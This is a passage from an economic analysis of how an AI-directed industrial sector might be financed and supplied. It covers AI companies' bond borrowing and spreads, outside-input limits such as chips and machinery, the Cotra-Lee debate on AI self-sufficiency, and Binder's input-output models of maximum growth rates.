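Private credit, which investment funds lend directly without a public bond sale, is harder to count. Borrowers often place these loans in separate companies that own a single data centre. In October 2025, for example, Meta moved a $27 billion project in Louisiana into a joint venture 80% owned by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages. CFi.CN cautions that its bond figures leave out a large amount of this kind of off-balance-sheet financing.

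Chip suppliers have also started to arrange finance. Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that Broadcom was raising $60 billion to pay for AI chips for Anthropic and other companies, and was planning another large deal for OpenAI. SpaceX was seeking $40 billion to buy chips from Nvidia.

Dependence on lenders will probably increase before it falls. CFi.CN reports a projection that the large cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, will reach a low of minus $200 billion in 2027 and recover as construction slows. Goldman Sachs expects them to sell a record $420 billion of bonds that year, 60% more than in 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed on a German investor site (*Tech-Anleihen*, 2026).

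### What the borrowing did to interest rates

Large technology companies used to borrow very cheaply. In August 2026, their bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average, up from 4.75% a year earlier, according to Mint. About a third of the increase came from higher yields on US government debt. The rest came from the spread (the extra interest a company pays compared with the government), which rose from 0.44 to 1.05 percentage points.

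Interest rates were rising for many reasons, including government borrowing, so the best evidence of AI's effect is the difference between what AI companies and other borrowers paid. In September, AI-related companies paid a spread of about 1.15 points, against 0.78 for investment-grade companies in general. *Tech-Anleihen* also gives a separate measure for technology companies as a whole, which paid less than the average investment-grade borrower from 2012 to 2025 but 0.15 points more by mid-November 2026.

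These amounts are modest for the strongest companies, but a weaker borrower has paid much more. Insurance against an Oracle default cost 2.13% of the insured debt per year in August, five times as much as a year earlier, while the cost for Alphabet rose only from 0.33% to 0.56%.

Higher rates normally discourage companies from issuing bonds, which gives investors time to absorb the existing supply. Vossos reports that this pattern held for a decade but reversed in 2026. By October, companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds, about 30% more than a year earlier, even though average yields had risen by 1.2 percentage points to 5.97%. Some companies did react to the higher cost. In one October week, American corporations sold only $11.4 billion of bonds, when dealers had expected at least $25 billion.

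AI companies were thus displacing other borrowers, much as they had displaced phone makers in the market for memory chips, partly because they made up so much of the bond market. The $309 billion they had borrowed by August equals only 1% of world saving but about 18% of the corporate bonds sold by October. Their actual share of bond sales was probably higher, since they kept borrowing in between. Bond investors cannot quickly draw on the rest of the world's savings, most of which go into houses, public works and companies' own projects.

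Lenders have good reason to be careful. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. According to CFi.CN, the large cloud companies' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. But those earnings still have to pay for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, and much of the increase may have come from businesses other than AI.

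The AI business is well short of the funding crossover. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue equals 16% of the four cloud companies' capital spending, and much of that revenue goes to costs. The figure omits the additional money that cloud companies earn from AI. In the toy model, the sector's net output passes 16% of seed investment after only three months. The slower start does not test Binder's growth rate, because today's data centres cannot build more data centres, but it means lenders have not yet seen returns close to those the model implies.

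In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) suggests that credit may determine the pace of the AI buildout. This is reasonable for companies that expect several years of negative cash flow, though Brill might be expected to emphasise credit because he heads a team that buys corporate debt at the investment firm Invesco.

Interest would be a minor cost for a sector that could grow at 0.6 a year. If the sector borrowed all its seed investment at 6%, interest would take about 7% of its net output at the funding crossover, and at 20%, less than a quarter. The greater danger is that lenders would wait for proof that automated factories work before funding them on a large scale. A two-year wait would delay the sector about as much as a 70% cut in seed investment.

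## How much the sector must still buy from outside

Outside money soon stops mattering because the sector's own output can replace it. One physical input can't replace another as easily. A sector with plenty of its own steel and robots still can't run the robots without chips, and if it doesn't make chips, it depends on an outside economy large enough to supply them.

### The size at which supply binds

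Let O be the outside economy's yearly output and S the sector's. Outsiders can spare a fraction a of their output. The sector must buy inputs worth a fraction m of its own output from them, and m is called its outside-input share. Supply binds, meaning that outsiders have nothing more to sell at any price, when mS = aO, or

S / O = a / m

The sector's share of world output is then a / (a + m). Prices would rise well before that point.

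The table uses a = 13%, the upper limit on seed investment. The figures only illustrate the formula, since nobody can measure m for a sector that doesn't exist yet. In the last column, the sector again starts at 0.5% of world output and doubles every year.

| Outside-input share, m | Sector's output relative to outside output when supply binds | Sector's share of world output | Years to get there |
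|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | 12% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 21% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 39% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 57% | 8.4 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 72% | 9.4 |
| 1% | 13 | 93% | 11.8 |

If m is 10%, the sector already makes up more than half of the world economy when supply binds. AI 2027 puts the threshold at a sector as large as the human economy, which would be right if m equaled a, 13% here.

The sector doubles in about a year, so each halving of m postpones the limit by only about a year. Cutting m from 100% to 1% would postpone it by about seven years. To avoid the limit, the sector would have to keep halving m almost every year or bring it to zero.

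Only inputs that the sector cannot make count towards m. Countries import many things they could produce at home because foreign suppliers are cheaper, and an AI-directed sector would do the same. Its purchases could therefore equal 30% of its output even if the inputs it could not make equaled only 5%. It would start making the rest itself once prices rose enough.

Engineers who study self-copying factories for the Moon use the word "closure" for the share of a factory's needs that it can meet itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly 100% closure as essential, counting both the components and the tools that make them. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) mentions a design with 80% closure, in which a fifth of each new factory's mass comes from Earth. If each factory weighed 100 tons and the number of factories doubled every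 cycle, the first cycle would require 20 tons from Earth and the tenth more than 10,000.

The missing fifth is also the hardest part to make. According to *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), nearly full closure is far easier than full closure because making chips takes heavy, advanced equipment. The paper also predicts that a fast-growing lunar industry would soon have to import huge amounts of electronics unless it reached full closure. On Earth, the price of the missing parts matters more than their weight, and chips are light but expensive, so a sector that made 99% of its inputs by weight could still have a large m.

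### The scarcest input

The 13% figure combines goods that cannot replace one another, such as cranes and houses, but the same formula works for each input separately. For input i, a_i is the amount outsiders can spare as a fraction of their total output, and m_i is the amount the sector must buy as a fraction of its own total output. The input with the lowest a_i / m_i runs short first.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares today's mix of American output with the mix in an automated economy growing as fast as possible, which provides the data for a rough ranking. The table is based on the assumptions that the outside economy has the American mix, that the sector buys everything it needs in the fast-growth mix, and that outsiders sell the sector all they make of each good.

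| Input | Share of output in the fast-growing economy, relative to today | Sector's size when supply binds, relative to the outside economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 times | 6% |
| Primary metals | 11 times | 9% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 times | 16% |
| Electronics | 5.8 times | 17% |
| Construction | 4.1 times | 24% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 times | 29% |

Machinery is the first outside supply to limit the sector, at less than half the size that the 13% average implies. But this changes as the sector makes more of its own inputs. If it made nine-tenths of its own machinery and metals and none of its electronics, electronics would limit it first.

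A shortage of one input does little harm if another can replace it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives copper as an example. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. The sector could accept the extra size in most uses, so a copper shortage would raise costs by a limited amount. The rare earth elements in strong magnets are harder to replace, because ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

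If the input is essential, the sector's growth depends on how fast the supply grows and how fast the sector's need for it shrinks:

growth of the sector ≈ growth of the input's supply + yearly fall in m_i

If mines raise their output of an essential ore by 5% a year and the sector needs 10% less of it per unit of output each year, the sector can grow by about 15% a year. The sector can reduce its need by redesigning its products or producing some of the ore itself.

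### An example with advanced chips

Chips could plausibly be the binding input, because they are essential and hard to make. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes about 5 cents of data-centre capital for each dollar of yearly pay that AI replaces, and chips make up about half of that capital. If pay would otherwise have equalled half the value of the sector's output, each dollar of yearly output requires about 1.2 cents' worth of chips. To double in a year, the sector must install that amount again, so m for chips is about 1.2%.

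Chip makers' revenue gives a rough idea of the supply. In August, the market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide chip revenue of $1,555 billion for 2026, with 36.5%, or about $570 billion, coming from AI data centres. High memory prices inflate that figure. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise 125% and NAND flash prices 234% in 2026. At 2025 prices, the chips going to AI data centres might be worth about $400 billion.

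If the sector could get half of these chips, it would have $200 billion worth a year. That is enough for a sector with a yearly output of about $16 trillion to double in a year. Chip supply would start to limit growth once the sector reached about 14% of the size of the outside economy.

This threshold depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing it takes to replace a worker. The series' central figure comes from Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the sector needed ten times as many chips, the threshold would fall to 1.4%. The calculation also leaves out replacements for old chips, chips inside robots and machines, and the computing used to train new AI systems. Including these would lower the threshold further.

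The supply of chips would also grow. The industry statistics body WSTS (2026) forecasts that sales of logic chips, which include processors, will grow 27% in 2027. Gartner's August forecast is for 20% growth in revenue from all chips other than memory. If the quantity available to the sector grows 25% a year, a sector that starts at 0.5% of world output and doubles yearly reaches the limit after about seven years, when it is just over half the size of the outside economy. If it needed ten times as many chips, it would reach the limit after a little over two years, at about 2% of the outside economy's size.

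After that, growth would slow gradually, because the sector would keep the chips it already had. It could still double in the first year at the limit. If it never learned to use fewer chips, its growth would drop to about 63% in the second year, 48% in the third and 41% in the fourth, and would eventually approach 25%. A shortage of ore or fuel would slow it much more abruptly, because production uses them up.

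To keep doubling indefinitely, the sector would have to cut the chips it needs per unit of output by 37.5% a year. This may be feasible for some time. Binder notes that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls rapidly every year, partly because better software gets more work out of the same chip. If the sector managed a 20% cut each year, its growth would settle at about 56% a year.

At first, making its own chips would only slightly reduce the share the sector must buy. Suppose the sector makes 5% of the chips it needs and triples its chip production every year, while its need for chips doubles. The share it must buy falls from 95% to 89% after two years and 43% after six, then reaches zero about a year and a half later. For most of that time, better software would do more than new chip plants to relieve the shortage.

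New plants in industries such as semiconductors also need a long period of commissioning before they work properly, so *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds a delay after construction for these industries.

### Whether a separate industrial core could form

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an automated sector could grow without the rest of the economy. It disputes a common argument that automating a fraction X of the economy can raise output by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − X). By that argument, automating 95% of the economy could raise output at most 20-fold, because the remaining 5% becomes the bottleneck.

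The post rejects the argument's assumption that every industry has to grow in proportion. A country that makes ten times as many machines does not need ten times as many lawyers. The post therefore describes the economy as a graph, with industries as points and purchases as the links between them. A group of industries that supply one another, such as mines, smelters and machine-tool plants, forms a subgraph. It can expand as fast as its equipment and raw materials allow, provided it can buy what it lacks "at the edges", where it trades with other industries. The post gives semiconductors and rare earths as examples of such purchases.

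Purchases at the edges determine m. The post predicts that they will be small per unit of output, but one commenter doubted that the core would need so few. Almost every industry is within three supply-chain links of steel, concrete or copper wire, and most need a similar list of staple goods. To separate from the rest of the economy, the core would have to make nearly all of these goods at competitive prices, and it would need to be at least as large as a big country's economy.

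The post's author agreed that the core would be very large, but thought it would be much smaller than today's manufacturing industry, which mainly serves consumers. The author also accepted that the 1 / (1 − X) limit would hold until enough of the supply chains closed.

In the ranking above, outside machinery runs out when the sector is about 6% the size of the outside economy. If the commenter is right about the size of the core, the sector would have to make many of its own machines before it was large enough to make everything else.

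Binder uses the same arithmetic as the 1 / (1 − X) argument and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then.

This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. Another commenter on the graph post pointed out that an airline pilot can't retrain as a paediatrician in a day. The last 5% might consist of jobs such as repairing lithography machines, which few people know how to do. A shortage of those people could limit production long before it had grown 20-fold.

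Binder claims that an autonomous sector needs no labour or inputs from the rest of the economy. This is true in his calculations, where the outside-input share is zero by assumption. He treats the economy as closed, with no foreign trade, and gives it automated versions of all the industries in the American accounts. The calculations give good reason to think such an economy could grow quickly once it existed, but they do not show that a young sector could do without outside suppliers.

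### Self-sufficient AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could reach that point. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra's test is whether AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

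To pass the test, a sector would need an outside-input share of zero, since no outside economy would be left to buy from. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build the data centres and power plants to run them, and maintain it all. But a sector that failed the test could still outgrow the rest of the world economy. For example, a sector that had to buy only a lubricant worth 0.1% of its output would stop working without humans, but the outside economy might easily meet its demand until the sector was very large.

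Lee's first objection is that physical technology spreads slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear on every pavement. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Reliability matters because a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would not be worth using.

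Cotra thinks weak AI holds robots back more than weak bodies do, and asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs would then follow a predictable curve, but doesn't agree that reliability would. Steady doubling would fit Lee's estimate. If companies made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production annually, they would take about 13 years to make 100 million in total. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions within a few years, because investors would divert much of the world's machinery to making robots.

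Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that workers have but manuals don't record. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings a particular machine needs would be gone.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profits, because replacing the staff might not make a chip factory run much faster. Lee's example removes all the human specialists at once, but Cotra's point is stronger for a sector that grows alongside them, since its AI systems could learn from them for years. Tacit knowledge could still delay the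 start of each new chip plant, and so keep m high for longer.

Lee also stresses that supply chains are widely scattered. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the remaining 1%. Other workers climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee therefore thinks that even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that a similar number sustain today's AI systems, but she can imagine general-purpose robots eventually reducing that number to thousands.

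This disagreement matters less to the sector's growth than the gap between the two forecasts suggests. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin in much the same way. The sector could probably hire tens of millions of people, because that is around 1% of the world's workforce.

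If a sector began with 1% of the world's workers and the number it needed doubled every year, it would need all of them in under seven years. But if automation halved the number of workers needed per unit of output each year, the sector could keep doubling its output annually with the same workforce. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs. By Binder's arithmetic, that would let production grow 20-fold to 100-fold, provided that people with the right skills are available where the work is.

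### Evidence that dependence is falling

Spending is easiest to observe, but price rises distort it. In Gartner's August forecast, memory rises from 27% of chip revenue in 2025 to 54% in 2026, largely because of higher prices. Quantities, such as the number of chips or machine tools the sector buys per unit of its output, are a better measure.

The fraction of outside production that goes to AI, a, is separate from m. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for more than 53% of chip revenue by 2030. That would raise a, because suppliers would be reserving more of their output for AI, but it would not show that AI systems needed fewer outside chips. A fall in m could also mislead if it came from a takeover. If AI began to direct an existing chip factory, the factory would become part of the sector and m would fall, even though the same technicians still kept it running.

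Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that produces and powers AI, count the people it needs, and repeat the count over time. She suggests starting with how automated TSMC's factories and the power industry are now. She and Lee would both track how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Lee pays particular attention to what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. If automation advances rapidly but companies build few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines still need people for the last few per cent of the work.

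Another sign would be products redesigned to remove tasks that only people can do. A commenter on the graph post had heard that Tesla's robots struggled with soft materials such as cloth and insulation. The author replied that engineers can often avoid the problem by replacing flexible wires with rigid conductors, or by making foam inside the part that needs it, as refrigerator makers do.

A more direct test is to consider what would happen if an outside input disappeared. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines milestones by how much output an industry would lose without its human workers. Today every major industry would lose all of its output. She calls the point at which machines could produce something alone "adequacy", and the point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people "parity".

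The same method works for purchased inputs. If a strike or an export ban cut off the sector's supply of outside chips, its growth over the following months would show how much it still depended on them. The interruption would have to outlast the sector's stocks, since a sector with a year's supply would look self-sufficient for a year.

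## How input-output models represent the change

How soon outside machinery or chips run short depends on what each industry needs from the others and how quickly each can expand. Input-output tables record those needs. Binder uses the American tables to calculate the fastest growth a fully automated economy could sustain and how long today's economy would take to reach that pace.

An input-output table has a row for each kind of good and a column for each industry. The entry where the aluminium row meets the aircraft column is the value of the aluminium that aircraft makers buy in a year. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Projecting five years of ordinary growth is a much milder test than projecting an economy that doubles every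 year, but his result shows that the tables can track how industries depend on one another.

### The fastest sustainable growth

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder divides the American economy of 2017 into 398 sectors. One set of tables lists the materials and services each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car or the electricity in a smelter. Another lists the equipment and buildings each sector needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and how fast they wear out. Private companies' equipment and buildings come to about $27 trillion. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry relies on, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.

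If the economy reinvests everything and has no foreign trade, its output must exactly cover these needs:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every sector's yearly output. Ax is the materials and services the sectors use up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and Bx is the stock of capital they need. If every sector grows at rate g, its capital has to grow at g too, so gBx is the year's new equipment and buildings.

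An example with two industries and no wear shows how this determines g. Suppose that making $1 of machinery a year takes 20 cents of electricity and $1 of installed machines, and that making $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of installed machines. An economy that makes $100 of machinery a year then needs $20 of electricity and $100 + $80 = $180 of installed machines. If all its new machinery goes into expansion, it grows by 100/180, or about 0.56 a year. An economy that made $100 of each product a year would need $500 of installed machines and, if it kept that mix, could grow by only 0.2 a year.

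In most mixes, some goods pile up while others run short, but one mix lets every industry grow at the same rate with nothing left over. Mathematicians call that mix's growth rate an eigenvalue. A theorem guarantees that only one such mix contains a positive amount of every good, and its eigenvalue is the maximum growth rate.

Dollar figures here only represent physical quantities. If steel had cost twice as much in 2017 and every industry had still used the same tonnage, g would be the same.

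To replace the human workers, Binder adds a sector that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working almost nonstop, replaces about four full-time employees who each earn $70,000. Companies therefore need about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies for each dollar of yearly pay for physical work. They also buy computing for every job they automate. Together these costs lower g only from 0.61 to 0.56, because robots and computers are a small part of what factories need.

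The table gives the annual growth rate as Binder adds further costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. Emergency utilisation means running around the clock with pauses for maintenance, and the last column is for running without pauses.

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
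| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At emergency utilisation, the economy doubles every 1.2 years before consumption is deducted and every 2.2 years afterwards. The consumption row is illustrative, since nobody knows how much of their output the owners of an automated economy would reinvest.

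Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, capital put to work grows by about a third in six months, so a building that ties up materials for that long effectively requires a third more capital. Binder's figures are based on an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of building.

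Metal ores have little effect on the result. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This lowers g by only about 0.02. Oil matters more, because building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves.

The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeats the calculation with free labour and coarser tables for 18 rich countries, setting aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data look unreliable. Rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Forethought used different methods to estimate how quickly self-replicating robots could double in number with current physical technology, and also got a doubling time on the order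 of a year.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes far too few machines and metals for that. It would first have to shift output from consumer goods and services towards machinery, metals, construction and energy, a process called recomposition.

Binder's transition model estimates how long this would take. It uses 71 sectors because finding the best path with 398 would take too much computing. The coarser data lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71 a year at emergency utilisation.

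A planner decides at each moment how much every sector produces and which sectors get new equipment. A sector can produce less than its installed capacity allows, but not more. Households continue to receive exactly what they consume today. Existing foreign trade continues and net exports stay fixed, so domestic industry has to produce everything the economy adds.

The planner's goal is to finish with as much capacity as possible in the fastest-growing mix. Binder finds that a different goal would change little if it were far enough in the future. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would also begin with machine tools and steel, and switch to shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

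The sectors of this economy grow at different speeds, so it has no single doubling date. Binder uses utilities, mainly electricity, as his proxy for overall size. They are also the slowest of the essential sectors to expand. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach two, four and eight times today's output if new equipment starts working immediately.

| Scenario | Maximum growth rate per year | Two times | Four times | Eight times |
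|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's operating hours | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency utilisation | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At today's operating hours, with robots and computing at cost, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. An economy already in the fastest-growing mix would double every 1.3 years.

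The two-industry example has the same pattern. Suppose annual output starts at $100 of machinery and $100 of electricity, and households always use $80 of the electricity. Machinery output grows at a rate of 0.56 a year from the start. But machine makers use only a fifth of the electricity at first, so even fast growth in their use adds little to the total. Electricity output takes 3.2 years to double, 1.8 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time.

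The first doubling is slow because the growing part of the economy starts out small compared with everything people already use, not because that part grows slowly. The toy model of seed investment has a slow first doubling for the same reason.

### Where the crossover appears

The transition model has no boundary between an AI-directed sector and an outside economy, so it has no point when outside suppliers run short. One way to find the crossover is to treat today's output as the outside economy and everything above it as the sector. The sector then makes up half of a market once the market has doubled, three-quarters once it has quadrupled and seven-eighths once it has grown eightfold.

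On this count, the sector would account for half of all electricity after 2.4 years at emergency utilisation, and seven-eighths after 4.9 years. Even though the model has no market prices, the sector would account for half of all machinery and primary metals much sooner, because the planner doubles their output within months. The count understates the sector's share, because the planner also redirects some of today's output to the buildout.

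Total output at 2017 prices gives slightly different dates. Consumption is fixed and starts at about four-fifths of output, so output has roughly doubled when the saving rate reaches 60%. At emergency utilisation, the model's saving rate passes that level by the second year. By the fourth year it approaches 90%, which means output is roughly seven times its starting level, while utilities have just passed four times theirs. The sector therefore looks larger when measured in dollars at 2017 prices than in kilowatt-hours.

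The sector reaches half of total output much sooner here than in the opening example, where a sector that began at 0.5% of world output and doubled every year took eight years. Growth is faster here because the planner can assign all of the country's capital-goods industries to the buildout on the first day, whereas a real sector would have to buy that capacity.

AI 2027 predicts that trade will let the robot economy grow faster than it could alone until it is as large as the human one. In the transition model, whether growth slows around this crossover depends on the industry. Machinery and metals follow the path that AI 2027 describes. They first double in months, faster than the economy can sustain, because the planner diverts steel, parts and electricity to them from other uses. Once most of what could be diverted has gone to the buildout, their growth slows towards the maximum sustainable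 rate. Utilities speed up towards the same rate, so growth in energy rises over time.

### Construction delays and saving

These dates assume that a factory or power plant starts work as soon as the materials for it exist. The next table adds a uniform delay between investing and producing, and limits the share of output the economy may save. It shows how many years utilities take to reach two and four times today's output at emergency utilisation.

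| Maximum saving rate | No delay: two times | No delay: four times | Six months: two times | Six months: four times | One year: two times | One year: four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | Over 10 |

Each month of delay adds about three months to the first doubling, because the economy has to go through several rounds of investment, each of which has to wait for the one before it. New machine tools make more machine tools, which make parts for steelworks and then for power stations.

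Binder thinks that robot crews working round the clock could keep the average delay to between 0.3 and 0.5 years, in which case utilities would take about four years to double for the first time. If delays added the same amount of time at today's operating hours, the first doubling would take about six years.

The saving rate has less effect. Saving more than about 70% brings no gain because the capital-goods industries cannot use the extra money any faster, and limiting saving to 50% makes little difference. A 30% limit adds 1 to 1.5 years to the first doubling. With a 20% limit, which is close to the current US private investment rate, the first doubling still takes less than six years if there are no delays.

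Households could reach the high saving rates by holding their consumption constant while output grew. Few societies would accept that for long, and Binder thinks some growth in consumption is more realistic. But he finds that consumption cannot rise across all industries in the first year, because several already send all their leftover output to consumers.

The planner could also tear down or convert existing buildings and equipment. The American economy has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them houses, shops and offices. People still need most of these assets, and a house contains little that a factory can use. Even if the planner recovered an unrealistically large part of their value, the first doubling would come at most a few months sooner. Putting off purchases of durable goods such as cars would also help little, because they make up less than 2% of consumption. A wartime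 conversion of car plants, like the one AI 2027 imagines, could therefore help particular industries get started but would do little to speed up the growth of energy supply.

### What the model leaves out

The maximum growth rate depends only on physical requirements, not on market prices. In a real economy, though, prices help determine whether companies build the right things in time. The planner knows that machinery output will need to double within months and then double again, and builds the capacity in advance. A machine-tool company would have to expect those orders and trust that they would last. A market could in principle follow the planner's path if every company foresaw this demand and could borrow freely. Memory makers in 2025 did not foresee demand nearly that well, and the price buyers paid rose more than fivefold as a result.

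The model's times are therefore the shortest possible for an isolated economy that keeps today's production methods. Other methods could shorten them. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months if it used existing or past techniques better suited to cheap labour and fast reinvestment.

Holding net exports fixed rules out the exchange of simple goods for foreign machines that made East Asian growth so fast. In the two-industry example, suppose foreigners also sold the country $100 of machines a year on credit, as much as it made for itself at the start. Electricity would double after 2.3 years instead of 3.2, and the second and third doublings would each come a little over a year earlier. Foreign machines would give the country a lasting head start but not raise its long-run growth rate. A country with a quarter of world output might find suppliers on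 that scale, but if the whole world automated at once, nobody would have spare machines to sell.

Some countries would also need to change their industrial mix less than the United States. When a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked about China, Binder had found no reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital. China's large machinery and metals industries should shorten the transition too, so a world model that started from the American mix would probably overestimate how long the first doubling would take.

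The model also skips partial automation by starting with a fully automated economy. This assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because fast growth requires robots and other machines to run mines, factories, building sites and power plants, but doesn't require AI to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The model starts with almost no robots and passes 20 million around the fourth year. If each replaces four workers, they do the work of 80 million people, about half of the American workforce. If robots came late, people who had lost office jobs could do some of the physical work under AI direction, but probably not all of it.

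Forethought argues that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years at this stage. Binder's figures suggest that extra labour alone would not be enough, because even with free labour, utilities need 7.2 years to grow eightfold at today's operating hours. To reach tenfold growth that quickly, AI would also have to improve production methods or get much more out of existing plants.

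The emergency figures are most doubtful for the first years, because they depend on every plant running round the clock from the start, before there are enough robots to staff the extra shifts. If operating hours lengthened only as robots became available, the first doubling of utilities would take 2.4 to 4.3 years, plus any construction delays.

Early projects might also be delayed longer than later ones. Binder acknowledges that investors may need time to redirect their money and that automated builders will still be learning, though any earlier expansion of capital-goods industries would offset part of the extra delay. If an early month of delay does as much harm as the table implies, waiting six months longer for the first factories would do more harm than limiting saving to 30%.

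Power is another weak point, because utilities determine the growth rate and the model assumes they expand using today's fuels. Coal and gas would last well beyond the first few doublings, but burning that much would badly damage the climate. Solar panels and batteries would avoid that, but the growth rate of 0.45 a year given earlier for such an economy assumes costs projected for 2030 and only four hours of storage. A commenter objected that a reliable supply needs far more than four hours, and Binder agreed. Adding batteries would raise the capital needed per kilowatt-hour and make the first doubling even slower.

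### Whether chips would hold growth back

Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck to expanding physical capital, because doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion but wanted the question analysed.

Binder, who posts on the forum as djbinder, distinguished how fast the economy could grow with the equipment that exists today from how fast it could grow with today's technology once it had the right mix of equipment. His growth rate is for the second case, in which he saw no chip bottleneck. This is because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and investors can compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants in advance.

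A rough calculation supports this answer. Suppose a chip plant takes two and a half years to build. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, output will be about 4.4 times as large when the plant opens, so investors have to build 4.4 times the capacity that today's demand would justify. If chip plants would otherwise be 2% of all capital, the economy needs about 7% more capital in total, and its growth rate falls by about 6%. The slowdown is this small only if investors order the plants two and a half years before they are needed.

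The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that whether chips become a bottleneck depends on whether a huge increase in spending can quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times. The shortage might come after the fourth doubling instead of during the first. This concerns today's equipment, which is also what matters for the crossover.

The transition model addresses that question, and its results made Binder sceptical that chips would be a bottleneck. But he had not investigated in detail, and acknowledged that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector. The model has 71 sectors and includes chip making in electronics, so the planner can in effect turn a factory that assembles computers into one that makes processors.

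The 398-sector model partly shares this problem. It lists chips separately, but the government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives each detailed sector the figure for its group. Chip makers therefore appear to need no more equipment per dollar of sales than electronics companies in general, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories to build.

A third participant suggested that the difficulty might apply only to the most advanced chips. These depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits using machines that are hard to produce quickly. Factories for older kinds of chip might be much easier to build in large numbers. That would help with the chips in motors, sensors and power equipment, but less with AI processors, because older chips use more power for the same computing and power is already the slowest input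 to expand.

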